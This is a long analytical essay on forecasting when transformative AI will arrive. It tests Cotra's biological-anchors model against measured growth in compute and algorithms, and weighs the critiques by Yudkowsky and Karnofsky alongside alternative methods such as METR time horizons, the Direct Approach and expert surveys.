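| Model's computation compared with the brain's | A third as much instead of ten times as much | 2039 | 42% |
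| Algorithms | Compute needed halves every 1.5 years, without limit | 2041 | 34% |
| Spending ceiling | 0.1% of GDP instead of 1% | 2057 | 24% |
| Credence that no anchor is high enough | Zero instead of 10% | 2046 | 28% |
| Computation of evolution | A thousand times lower or higher | 2048 or 2051 | 25% either way |

The median date is fragile to errors in the estimate of the brain's speed, but much less so to errors in the estimate of evolution's total computation. Each tenfold change in the brain's speed moves the median by roughly ten years, because five of the six anchors use the speed and the training formula amplifies it in three of them. The evolution estimate is far less certain, but a thousandfold error in it moves the median by two years at most. It affects only one anchor, which has a 10% credence and requires more compute than will be available for most of the century.

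Price and the brain-to-model ratio shift the median by similar amounts in opposite directions, but their effects on the chance of arrival by 2036 are very different. The effect of slower price declines builds gradually, reducing affordable compute by only half an order of magnitude by then. A lower training requirement has its full effect from the start, so it raises the chance by 2036 by 17 percentage points. For anyone mainly concerned about early arrival, the brain's speed, horizon length and spending therefore matter more than the long-run price of chips.

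The ranking of parameters also depends on the ranges chosen. The analysis varies the brain's speed across all of Carlsmith's main range, but for algorithmic progress it uses a rate that Hobbhahn considered plausible in 2022, less than half as fast as the one Epoch AI later measured. The 35-year gap between the two results for the brain's speed also depends on the slow growth of effective compute after the 2030s in Cotra's model.

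## Checking the 2020 forecast against what happened

Six years of data can be used to test Cotra's assumptions about spending, prices and algorithms, but nobody can measure the training requirement until somebody trains a transformative model. Events have not refuted the 2050 median either. People who say the forecast missed are comparing it with newer forecasts, most of which fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

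The most detailed comparison is John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025). Crox put growth rates measured by Epoch AI into Davidson's model, which extends Cotra's by letting partly capable AI speed up research.

### Growth rates

The table gives yearly multiples, so 2.5 means that a quantity grows 2.5-fold a year. Cotra's totals use the faster of her algorithmic rates.

| Trend | Cotra, to 2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Davidson | Measured |
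|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 4 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | 1.3 | Barely above 1 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Physical compute | 5.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 4 to 5 |
| Algorithms | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 7.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 12 |

Spending and prices do not quite account for the measured growth in physical compute. Developers also trained their models for longer, a factor that neither Cotra nor Davidson included.

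Astral Codex Ten says that both forecasters were close on spending and prices and badly wrong only on algorithms. That fits Cotra's figures up to 2025. She expected a $1 billion training run by then, and a commenter on *Takeoff speeds update* cites an Epoch AI estimate of $400 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released early that year. The claim fits Davidson's model less well, because physical compute in the model grew less than half as fast as it really did. Algorithms account for only a little over half of his shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude.

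Astral Codex Ten attributes a forecast of 3.6-fold yearly growth in effective compute to both Cotra and Davidson, against a measured 10.7-fold. That figure is a rough average for Cotra and does not fit Davidson. Crox gives 2.5 for Davidson's model and lists training budgets growing 1.9-fold a year and algorithms improving 1.3-fold, which multiply to about 2.5. For Cotra, five years of growth at 10.7 produces 230 times as much effective compute as growth at her average rate of 3.6, but only six times as much as growth at her early rate of 7.5. Most of the disagreement between her model and newer forecasts is therefore about the slowdown she expected after 2025.

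### How Davidson's model gets to 2030

According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's model gives 2030 once Epoch AI's numbers replace the original ones. Crox's results show that the growth rates alone do not get it there:

- With Davidson's original inputs, AI can automate the whole economy in 2040.
- With the measured growth rates, the date is late 2034.
- With a lower training requirement and the original growth rates, it is 2032.
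- With both changes, it is late 2028.

The 2030 figure is Crox's average after allowing for more cautious assumptions. He attributes about half of the change to the growth rates and calls the other half more debatable.

The other half comes from lowering the training requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², which he did without using biology. He guessed that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, weighted by economic value, and estimated that training them took about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. Davidson had judged that going from 1% automation to 100% would take about six more orders of magnitude. Starting from 2.5% leaves a little over five orders of magnitude, which puts the requirement at about 2 × 10³² FLOP.

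The 2.5% figure is the weakest part of the estimate, and Crox concedes that it is hard to ground empirically. His main evidence was a set of research engineering tasks on which late-2024 models scored about as well as human researchers given four hours. His cautious scenario assumes 1% and a gap of eight orders of magnitude, which raises the requirement to 10³⁵ FLOP and, with slower growth, delays full automation to 2036. In his aggressive scenario, which assumes 10% and a gap of 4.5 orders of magnitude, AI automates every task by the end of 2026, but this had not happened as of early December 2026.

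Crox's requirement falls between the medians of Cotra's short-horizon and genome anchors, so it is compatible with her distribution. But it replaces a guess about brains with a guess about how much of a researcher's job AI can already do, and the forecast date is about equally sensitive to either guess.

### Why the algorithmic estimate was low

Cotra started from the 16-month halving time in Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers and lengthened it to between 2 and 3.5 years. Over six years, a halving time of 2.5 years gives a fivefold gain. The study's rate would have given a 23-fold gain, and the measured rate of threefold a year gives about 730-fold. Her adjustment made the estimate worse, but most of the error came from the rate she started with.

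Astral Codex Ten explains this by the difficulty of the task. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies roughly tenfold depending on what researchers measure. By 2019, researchers had already found most of the easy savings on the 2012 image test, but there was still plenty of room for savings on the hardest tasks AI could then do. Cotra had instead expected progress to be fastest on narrow problems with a clear score.

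The same study contained hints of this. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* pointed out that Hernandez and Brown had found faster efficiency gains for some language and game-playing systems. Another commenter had heard by 2022 that newer data suggested efficiency was doubling every year. In Cotra's defence, the only other systematic survey she knew of mostly covered the period before deep learning took off.

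Cotra's cap on the total gain from better algorithms was also a problem. For the medium-horizon anchor, she set it at a thousandfold by 2100. Algorithms improving threefold a year would pass that cap in a little over six years, or about now. In the simplified model from the sensitivity tests, a threefold rate barely moves the median from 2050 if her caps remain, but moves it to 2033 if they are removed.

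The 2033 result depends on algorithms improving more than a millionfold between 2020 and 2033, and nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible.

### Cotra's revisions

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gives a 15% chance of it by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) reported the change, and a reader wanted the 15% figure in that title so that nobody would think they were safe until 2040.

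Her most important reason was a lower bar for "transformative". She had pictured a model that could do nearly all the work of a remote employee, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because AI that could do this would soon automate everything else. If people would need ten years to develop an AI scientist from some starting point, AI systems that sped up the work tenfold would need one year. A faster rate of algorithmic progress was not among her main reasons.

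This also made short training horizons more plausible. She had expected long ones mainly because she thought a transformative model must learn unfamiliar skills efficiently, and an AI that only had to write and test machine-learning code might not need to. She therefore began giving significant weight to the possibility that scaling a language model up to roughly the size of a brain would be enough. She also decided that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed, which has the same effect as lowering the training requirement by the same factor.

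The new probabilities in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* were personal judgements. Commenters noticed that they were uneven, with 10% for the years up to 2026, only 5% for the next four, and 20% for the six after that. One thought the figures would make more sense if the first date were 2027 or 2028.

Cotra has since joined METR, which defines an AI agent's "time horizon" as the time humans need for tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. In January 2026, when the best model's time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours, she predicted that the longest would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than 40.

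By March she had explained why this was too low, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours. She had based the earlier forecast on a doubling time of about seven months, the average since 2019, with a small allowance for faster recent growth. During 2025 the doubling time had been closer to three and a half months, which would have given a forecast of 54 hours. She concluded that the trend over the previous year would have been a better guide than the average since 2019.

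She also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated during 2026, meaning that a company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by only a quarter. She thought this much more likely within three to five years. She gave no new median for transformative AI, but automating AI research would meet her 2022 definition, so her estimate is presumably now well before 2040.

### How fast algorithms improve

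The measured threefold a year is itself uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates, all with halving times of six to eight months. One is Epoch AI's, based on the training compute needed to reach a fixed performance. Another is a guess by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. The third starts from the prices of openly available models and subtracts the fall in hardware prices. The third estimate adds less support, because the price of using a model can fall without any change in the compute needed to train it.

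Other estimates are much higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) put many AI tests on a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. An earlier paper led by Ho, which used models from 2012 to 2023, found a threefold yearly improvement.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, goes further. It estimates that, among models released from 2023 to 2025, the least compute used to reach a given score fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. The estimate covers only catching up with a level that somebody else has already reached, which may be much easier than reaching a new one. In the discussion of the analysis, a reader added that developers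 increasingly train their models to do well on the tests, and that test questions leak into the training data. The author accepted both as important limitations.

Part of the disagreement is about what to count as algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term a bit of a misnomer, because the usual measure includes savings from better data. A forecaster estimating when a training run becomes affordable can include savings from both algorithms and data, but the two may not continue at the same rate. Researchers can copy a better algorithm for free, while each improvement in data may cost more than the last.

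There may be no single multiplier. Crox cites David Schneider-Joseph's observation that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, does better than older designs at the size of today's models but worse at small sizes. The saving therefore depends on the scale at which it is measured. Other improvements, such as careful tuning, may help one family of models but not another. Cotra's model requires one number for a network far larger than any yet built, and that number can't be measured on existing models.

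The rate also seems to change over time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's time horizons also show a smaller acceleration of 40% in October 2024.

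Scores also rise when developers use more compute, so this does not show that algorithms are improving twice as fast. But the earlier threefold estimate, a constant rate fitted to models from 2012 to 2023, could be out of date.

### A 2026 training run in 2020 terms

The rate of algorithmic progress affects how present models compare with the anchors. For example, suppose a developer trains a model in 2026 with 10²⁶ FLOP, about three times the compute that Crox gives for GPT-4.

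Cotra's anchors are in FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so to compare a 10²⁶ FLOP run with them, we have to multiply its compute by the gain from six years of algorithmic progress. The last column of the table assumes that physical compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year and that algorithms keep improving at the rate in the first column.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Value in 2020 terms (FLOP) | Compared with the anchors' medians | Further wait for the medium-horizon median |
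|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (requirement halves every 2.5 years) | 5 × 10²⁶ | A twentieth of the lifetime anchor | 11 years |
| 3-fold | 7 × 10²⁸ | Seven times the lifetime anchor | 5 years |
| 6-fold | 5 × 10³⁰ | Half of the short-horizon anchor | 3 years |

The same training run can therefore be worth less than one anchor or nearly as much as two. This difference of four orders of magnitude is as wide as Carlsmith's range for the brain, and it comes entirely from the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Unlike an error in the brain estimate, it grows every year.

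If the compute required falls threefold a year, a training run in 2026 needs only 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pass the lifetime anchor's median, which is less than GPT-4 used. If it falls sixfold a year, the run needs far less. Developers have therefore passed that median at either rate without producing anything like a second Industrial Revolution. This counts against the lifetime anchor but does not rule it out, because half of its probability lies above the median and Cotra allowed several years for designing the model. The short-horizon anchor is still untested at the threefold rate and is only beginning to be tested at the sixfold rate.

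Cotra's assumptions allow a run of about 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, more than seven times the physical compute of the 10²⁶ FLOP run in the example. With her algorithmic gains, that would be equivalent to about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2020 terms. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the example run is equivalent to twelve times that, which puts it only about two and a half years ahead of her schedule. If they improved sixfold a year, it is about seven years ahead. A larger run would increase the lead.

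### Competing explanations for the miss

Astral Codex Ten treats Cotra's model as sound apart from one bad input. It argues that scaling laws mostly held, that progress stayed smooth enough to measure in effective compute, and that correcting the algorithmic estimate alone would have brought the forecast very close. The 2033 result above partly supports this, but it required correcting both the rate and the caps. Crox's 2030 result also relied on a new training requirement. Agreement with what the essay calls "the current vibes" is only weak evidence for a forecast, because current opinion could also be wrong.

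Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI and one of the critics, called the whole method invalid soon after Cotra used it. He expected researchers to find a new approach that would make her calculation irrelevant, but the existing approach was still working by early 2026. He also argued that the date would be earlier than hers, because people would look for something better if deep learning needed until the 2050s. Newer forecasts do give earlier dates than Cotra's.

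Yudkowsky returned to the subject in late 2025 with *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, in which he accused Open Philanthropy of promoting bad timelines and funding work based on them. In the discussion, Kokotajlo recalled that he got a median of about 2030 when he changed the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet to ones he believed. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method could produce 2030 or 2050, people did not admit that they chose the inputs after forming an intuition. Kokotajlo replied that using the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already think.

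Some critics suspect that a better algorithmic estimate would not have helped, because Cotra would have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Her 2022 revision shows that she could have, since she moved the median by ten years mostly by redefining the target and reconsidering the horizon, with little new data. But she also published every input, said which ones she trusted least and invited readers to change them, which someone protecting a conclusion would be unlikely to do. She also revised the date before ChatGPT made short timelines popular. We can't tell from the record what she would have done with a different estimate, but the critics are right that the evidence in 2020 did not force anyone to choose 2050, since by Cotra's own account defensible inputs gave medians from 2040 to 2090.

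In the same discussion, a defender of the report says the forecast was too late mainly because it left out AI speeding up AI research. The speedup may turn out to be important for the date, but it explains little of the growth up to 2025, since according to Astral Codex Ten it had barely begun by early 2026.

Another participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* thought it was too early to say whose forecast was more accurate. He inferred a median of 2028 to 2030 from two half-joking statements by Yudkowsky, one of them a bet that AI would kill everyone by 2030. He estimated that Yudkowsky will have been closer if AI that could replace humanity and run the economy arrives before 2037, and Cotra if it arrives later. He put the chance of it arriving before 2037 at 55%. Yudkowsky replied that he had never given a date, and had said only that nobody knew and that Cotra's was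 too late.

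## Deciding how much confidence such a forecast deserves

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky argued that biological computation carries no information about when advanced AI will arrive, so no correction to Cotra's inputs could fix her forecast. The essay is a dialogue, and the lines spoken by its "OpenPhil" character are his own reconstruction of Open Philanthropy's position. In his reply, Karnofsky relied on an argument he had published about two weeks before the essay, that Cotra's model helps limit the range of plausible dates even if it can't identify a single one.

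### Whether the brain is a useful comparison

Yudkowsky points out that assuming human-level AI will need as much computation as the brain is like assuming it will need as much energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will also need 20 watts, or that it should have arrived once engineers could supply a computer with that much power. We reject the energy argument because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. We know much less about how brains use computation, and even less about how the first human-level AI will use it, but Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect their computation needs to match more closely than their energy needs.

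This objection works well against the lifetime and evolution anchors, which take a biological total and use it, with or without an adjustment, as the total for a machine. It works less well against the anchors that use the training formula. A more efficient chip can halve the energy of a training run without changing the resulting model, whereas halving the computation usually makes the model worse. Computation therefore has a measured connection to performance that energy lacks. The comparison with watts still has some force against the step from the brain to a network of a certain size, because that step remains unmeasured.

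A commenter on the essay defended Cotra's emphasis on compute on different grounds. The commenter argued that compute has grown by many orders of magnitude over the history of AI, while the number of people working on AI has grown by only a few, so a forecast based on inputs should give the most weight to the input that changed most. This is a good reason to forecast with compute, but it gives no reason to start from estimates of the brain's computation.

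Yudkowsky also thought the brain figure was too high. He was confident that a sufficiently skilled designer could build a mind using fewer operations per second than a brain. Most neurons can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to work in a few slow steps, with an enormous number of cells working at once. A fast processor can imitate many slow ones by taking turns, but the reverse isn't possible in general. His argument is persuasive as a claim about the least computation that any program would need. But the forecast depends on which programs developers find in the next few decades, and they may find a much less efficient one first.

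### Whether new methods void the calculation

Yudkowsky argues that the arrival date depends on how much compute developers have, how much they know about building AI, and how much compute they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. He illustrates the problem with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could work out the date without knowing today's minimum.

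Cotra's model does account for growing knowledge, by lowering the compute required for training each year. Yudkowsky tested this assumption by applying it to the past. If better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years, a program built with 2006 techniques should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times as much compute as DeepMind's AlphaGo. He found this absurd, since researchers in 2006 could barely train networks of more than a few layers. In 2007 the leading entry in a $1 million contest to predict film ratings combined 107 separate models, because there was no standard way to get better answers from a single model by giving it more compute.

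The test shows that a single multiplier can't describe every kind of progress, though Cotra had not quite claimed that it could. In the passage of her report that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, she distinguished steady improvement from breakthroughs that make an impossible training run feasible, and based her halving times on evidence about steady improvement. Her model assumes that the big breakthrough, deep learning, had already happened by 2020.

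Developments since then have mostly favoured that assumption. Yudkowsky suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size Cotra had in mind would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. The models of 2026 are far more capable than that. They don't test his suspicion cleanly, because developers have added new stages of training, but these build on the old method rather than replace it. He also named mixture-of-experts designs as the sort of modest change that could invalidate her calculation if it worked well enough. Such designs are now common in large models, and the compute they save is counted in the measured rate of algorithmic progress. New methods made her dates too late, as he expected, but so far forecasters have been able to account for them by changing a number in the calculation.

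In the dialogue, "OpenPhil" points out an inconsistency in Yudkowsky's position. If a brain-sized network might not work at all, then the forecast could be far too early, and he can't also say that it is predictably too late. Yudkowsky grants "some justice" to this and separates two criticisms. The first is that the biological estimate, taken on its own terms, provides very little information about dates. The second is that his own view of AI implies that Cotra's dates are too late. A reader can accept either criticism without the other, and only the first is an objection to the method.

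### What a bound is worth

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms of Cotra's model. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will build transformative AI through one giant run of blind trial and error. He expects narrow systems to spread through the economy first, bringing in money, data and attention, until some combination of these systems can automate enough research to be transformative. The model leaves all of this out, and he says some of the factors it ignores are almost certain to matter.

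He uses it to decide which probabilities he could take seriously:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Estimates he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | Two in three | One in three to 90% |

These are judgements only loosely connected to the model's output. For 2060, for example, he reasons that developers will by then be "swimming in compute", with enough for nearly any training run that anyone has thought necessary. They will also have had forty years to solve the other problems, so he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived. On most topics he would express mild surprise as a probability of 60% or 65%, but here he lowers it to 50% because he thinks such a large claim carries a burden of proof.

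The argument supports the lower limits in the table better than the upper ones. If a very expensive method would probably work, then somebody will probably have succeeded by the time it is affordable, by that method or a cheaper one. The argument doesn't limit how early a cheaper method might appear. Yudkowsky's extreme example is a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. Karnofsky capped the chance by 2036 at 50% because long training horizons might put the necessary compute out of reach, fifteen years might be too short to assemble the data, and he saw no particular reason to expect a new paradigm so soon. The first reason depends on one of the model's least certain inputs, and the other two come from outside the model.

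The late bound could also be wrong, if the compute-intensive method doesn't work or if something other than compute holds developers back for decades. Cotra expected her model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the first few years, when data and testing would likely be obstacles, and to understate it in the long run, when somebody would probably have found another way to build it.

A forecaster could discard all six anchors and assume only that the requirement lies between the computation of one lifetime, 10²⁴ FLOP, and that of evolution, 10⁴¹ FLOP, with every order of magnitude equally likely. The median would then be about 3 × 10³² FLOP, which developers could afford in about 2037 on Cotra's assumptions about spending, prices and algorithms. If either end of the range is wrong by three orders of magnitude, the median moves by one and a half orders of magnitude and the date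 by about four years.

With the growth rates measured since 2020, the same range gives a date of about 2030, or about 2032 if we also rule out every requirement that developers have already passed. The growth rate therefore matters more here than a thousandfold error at either end of the range. These dates are only as good as the assumption behind them, which is open to dispute. But they show that a forecaster who knows almost nothing about the requirement can still get a fairly narrow range of dates if the requirement has an upper limit and compute keeps growing quickly.

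Yudkowsky objects that mixing several bad estimates and widening the ranges still leaves "a load of nonsense". The calculation only partly avoids this problem. It does not require an accurate figure for the brain or for evolution, but it does assume that some finite amount of compute would be enough with methods that people can find. Karnofsky thought in 2021 that something not far from the GPT design was a strong contender to meet that condition. Progress over the last five years has made this considerably more likely, which strengthens the bound even though the biological figures are no more accurate.

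### Why doubt about a model does not favour late dates

When a forecast is unreliable, people often go back to assuming that nothing unusual will happen soon. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls this the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the argument that because a situation is completely uncertain, everything will be fine. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press, and that society should go ahead with it. Alexander answers that if an alien starship a hundred miles long were approaching Earth, people would have little reason to relax just because nobody knew what it was going to do.

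A forecast can spread its probability over many years and still be very confident. A character in Yudkowsky's dialogue makes the same mistake about dates in mathematical form, arguing that a less confident forecaster should spread the probability over more years and that this moves the median later. Yudkowsky answers with a forecast whose median is 50,000 years away. By the character's standard it is extremely modest, because it is spread over far more years than any other. Yet it is very confident that human-level AI will not arrive in the next thousand years, giving that outcome about a 99% chance.

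Greater uncertainty about the training requirement makes both early and late dates more likely. Suppose the best guess puts the requirement 12 orders of magnitude above what developers can afford, and the error follows a bell curve. If the standard deviation is three orders of magnitude, there is a 2% chance that the true gap is less than six orders of magnitude. If the standard deviation is five, the chance is 12%. The chance that the gap is more than 18 orders of magnitude rises by the same amount, and the median stays at 12.

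Errors may be more likely in one direction than the other. Cotra's largest error made her date too late, and most of the people who had dismissed her forecast as unreliable were not expecting an earlier date. But someone who concludes from her error that every forecast is too late makes a similar mistake in the opposite direction. A forecaster in 2026 who assumes that compute will keep growing at its recent rate for another twenty years could arrive at a date that is much too early.

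If a model deserves little trust, the reader needs another basis for a forecast, and that basis must also be justified. Alexander suggests assigning 50% to a statement one knows nothing about. This rule fails for dates, because giving 50% to both arrival by 2040 and arrival by 2060 would imply no chance of arrival in between. He is more convincing in his later review of Cotra's model, where he treats such forecasts as small updates that turn near-total uncertainty into partial uncertainty.

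### Whether methods without biology are sturdier

Most forecasts that leave biology out depend on some other number that is about as hard to estimate, so they are probably not much more stable. This suggests that estimates of the brain are not the main source of fragility.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which Barnett and Besiroglu introduced in 2023, starts from how well a network predicts human text. An imperfect network's writing differs slightly in its statistics from a person's, so a good judge can tell the two apart after reading enough of it. The better the network predicts, the more text the judge needs. The model estimates how much training compute it would take before the judge could not tell the difference over a passage as long as, say, a scientific paper.

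The result depends heavily on the length of that passage. In scaling laws fitted to language models, the gap between a network's predictions and perfect ones shrinks slowly, roughly as the sixth root of compute. Making the passage ten times longer therefore raises the compute requirement about a millionfold. Effective compute takes about 6 years to increase that much if it grows 10.7-fold a year, and about 11 years if it grows 3.6-fold. In Cotra's formula, the estimate of the brain's speed would have to be wrong by a factor of about 2,000 to raise the requirement as much. The forecaster must also guess how much more text a human judge needs than an ideal one, and a tenfold error in that guess has an equally large effect.

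METR's measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete have the advantage of measuring AI directly. In February 2026 the best model's time horizon was about 12 hours. Reaching a month of work, or about 167 hours, would take just under four more doublings. That would happen in spring 2028 at the average rate since 2019, one doubling every seven months, or in spring 2027 at the faster rate of 2025. The choice of trend therefore changes the forecast by only about a year.

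The extrapolation is much less stable if compute growth slows. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. Slower compute growth therefore limits both training runs and algorithmic progress. In their model, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate halves the horizon's. Cotra treated algorithms and hardware as separate trends, so the same slowdown has less effect in her model.

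They then used OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than on the simple trend, because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. The dates are probably too late by now, since they start from the slower trend, but the size of the delays is informative.

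The evidence for proportionality is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, so that compute varied while the algorithms stayed the same. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, and a single slope accounted for about 90% of the variation within each set of results. The increase slowed somewhat at the highest levels of compute, and the researchers do not consider two families decisive. Their model also assumes there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI improves AI software quickly enough to keep progress accelerating without more chips. If one happens, a slowdown in compute would matter much less than they calculate.

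**The AI Futures Project's models.** This group, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, made the opposite assumption about speed. In one version of its 2025 forecast, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *D* months, all later ones together still fit into a fixed period:

*D* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10*D*

With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. In 2025 the blogger titotal criticised this curve, arguing that the group had not justified it well enough and that it makes the forecast depend very little on how capable AI is at the start. The arithmetic supports the second criticism. Ten doublings take 26 months and twenty take 35, so a starting horizon a thousand times shorter delays the result by only nine months.

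The date depends instead on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Twenty doublings take 35 months under that assumption, 51 months if each is 5% shorter, and 80 months if they are all equal. METR's data are consistent with some acceleration, but they can't distinguish a steady shortening of doubling times from a single drop around 2024. Sarma and colleagues report that in late 2025 Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, moved his own estimate from about 2027 to about 2030.

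**Expert surveys.** A survey has no parameters, but the answers depend heavily on the question.

| Respondents | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2022 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Full automation of labour | 2164 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
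| Experts, 2026 | AI beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047 |

The researchers' medians for the two milestones differed by 69 years in 2023. Sarma and colleagues take full automation to include deploying the machines throughout the economy, which would explain part of the gap. It is unlikely to explain all of it, and they report that rewording the question without changing the definition moves the answers by ten to fifteen years.

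The last two rows come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute. Their dates are similar to Cotra's 2050 but don't confirm it. The milestone is more demanding than hers in one respect, because a single occupation that is hard to automate can delay it, and the respondents assumed in their answers that it will happen this century.

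Surveys also have almost no record of success on this subject. In an analysis of 95 predictions about AI, cited by Sarma and colleagues, the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's. Experts also disagree widely. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

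Forecasts that don't use biology have also moved at least as much as Cotra's. The median on Metaculus, a forecasting website, went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although nobody had learned anything important about the brain in that time. For the next two or three years, extrapolating from measurements of AI is probably more reliable, because it doesn't need an estimate of the compute required for training. Beyond that, it depends on the future growth of compute as much as the biological models do.

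### What to ask of a forecast

A median date on its own is of little use. A reader can learn more from a few other figures, which a careful forecaster will have ready:

- **The exact event, and any condition attached to it.** The 2026 medians above assume arrival this century. Someone who gives that an 80% chance, and whose median on that condition is 2050, really believes that there is a 40% chance by 2050.
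- **The probability by the year that matters to the reader.** Cotra's aggressive assumptions changed her chance by 2036 far more than they changed her median.
- **The yearly growth in effective compute, and when it slows.** This determines how many years each tenfold error in the requirement is worth.
- **The inputs that have a single fixed value.** No amount of uncertainty in the other inputs will make up for a fixed value that is wrong, as Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress was.
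- **The effect of changing one input at a time.** In 2022 Alexander changed several of Cotra's inputs together, and Astral Codex Ten reports that the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. He had made computation more expensive and budgets smaller, but he had also sped up algorithmic progress and given more weight to the lifetime anchor. Changes that cancel one another can make a model look more stable than it is.

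Few conclusions hold for every plausible set of inputs. Early arrival of transformative AI remains possible under all of them, although its probability varies enormously. Even Cotra's conservative assumptions gave a 2% chance by 2036. A high probability of arrival this century does not hold for every set, because it depends on hardware continuing to improve.

Even when the compute requirement is this uncertain, the chance of arrival in any one year depends on how fast effective compute is growing at the time. If the requirement is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next 12 orders of magnitude, growth of one order of magnitude a year gives each year about an 8% chance, and growth of a quarter of an order gives about 2%. The percentages depend on the assumed range, but for any widely spread requirement, arrival is more likely in a year of fast growth than in a year of slow growth. A slowdown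 after 2028 would therefore make the average yearly chance of arrival lower in the following decades than in this one.

Sarma and colleagues similarly rate the growth of compute, the scale of investment and the general shift towards earlier dates as robust signals, but do not consider specific dates robust. Their ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurately they predict. The independence of the investment signal is doubtful because, as they acknowledge, the companies spending the most are often those making the boldest forecasts.

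The median is a poor guide when it falls in a period that the model describes badly. Cotra's median of 2050, for example, depended on her forecast of hardware prices after 2040, in which she had little confidence. The median is also a poor guide for decisions about the next ten years, because some inputs, such as the price of computation, can move it a long way while barely changing the probabilities for those years.

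Such a forecast also deserves less weight if forecasters would have arrived at it anyway. Yudkowsky cites the writer Charles Platt's generalisation that people always put human-level AI thirty years away, and Cotra's median in 2020 was 2050. Alexander was uneasy that four of her six anchors, despite differing enormously, gave dates within twenty years of 2050. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the anchors use the same estimate of the brain's speed and all use the same forecast of budgets and prices.

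### Deciding on a wide range

Many decisions can be made without a forecast date. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would avert a loss of *L* if transformative AI arrived by 2036. It is worth taking if the chance of arrival by then is greater than *C* ÷ *L*. Cotra thought any chance from 2% to 45% was defensible. Across that range, a precaution is always worth taking if it costs less than 2% of the loss and never if it costs more than 45%, so a better forecast would help only with the precautions in between.

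Estimating *C* is harder than it looks from the formula. Sarma and colleagues warn that the harms of acting too soon are easy to overlook because they are spread out and slow to appear. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones and prevent research that nobody will ever know about. If *L* is a catastrophe and *C* includes only the money spent, almost any action will seem justified under the formula.

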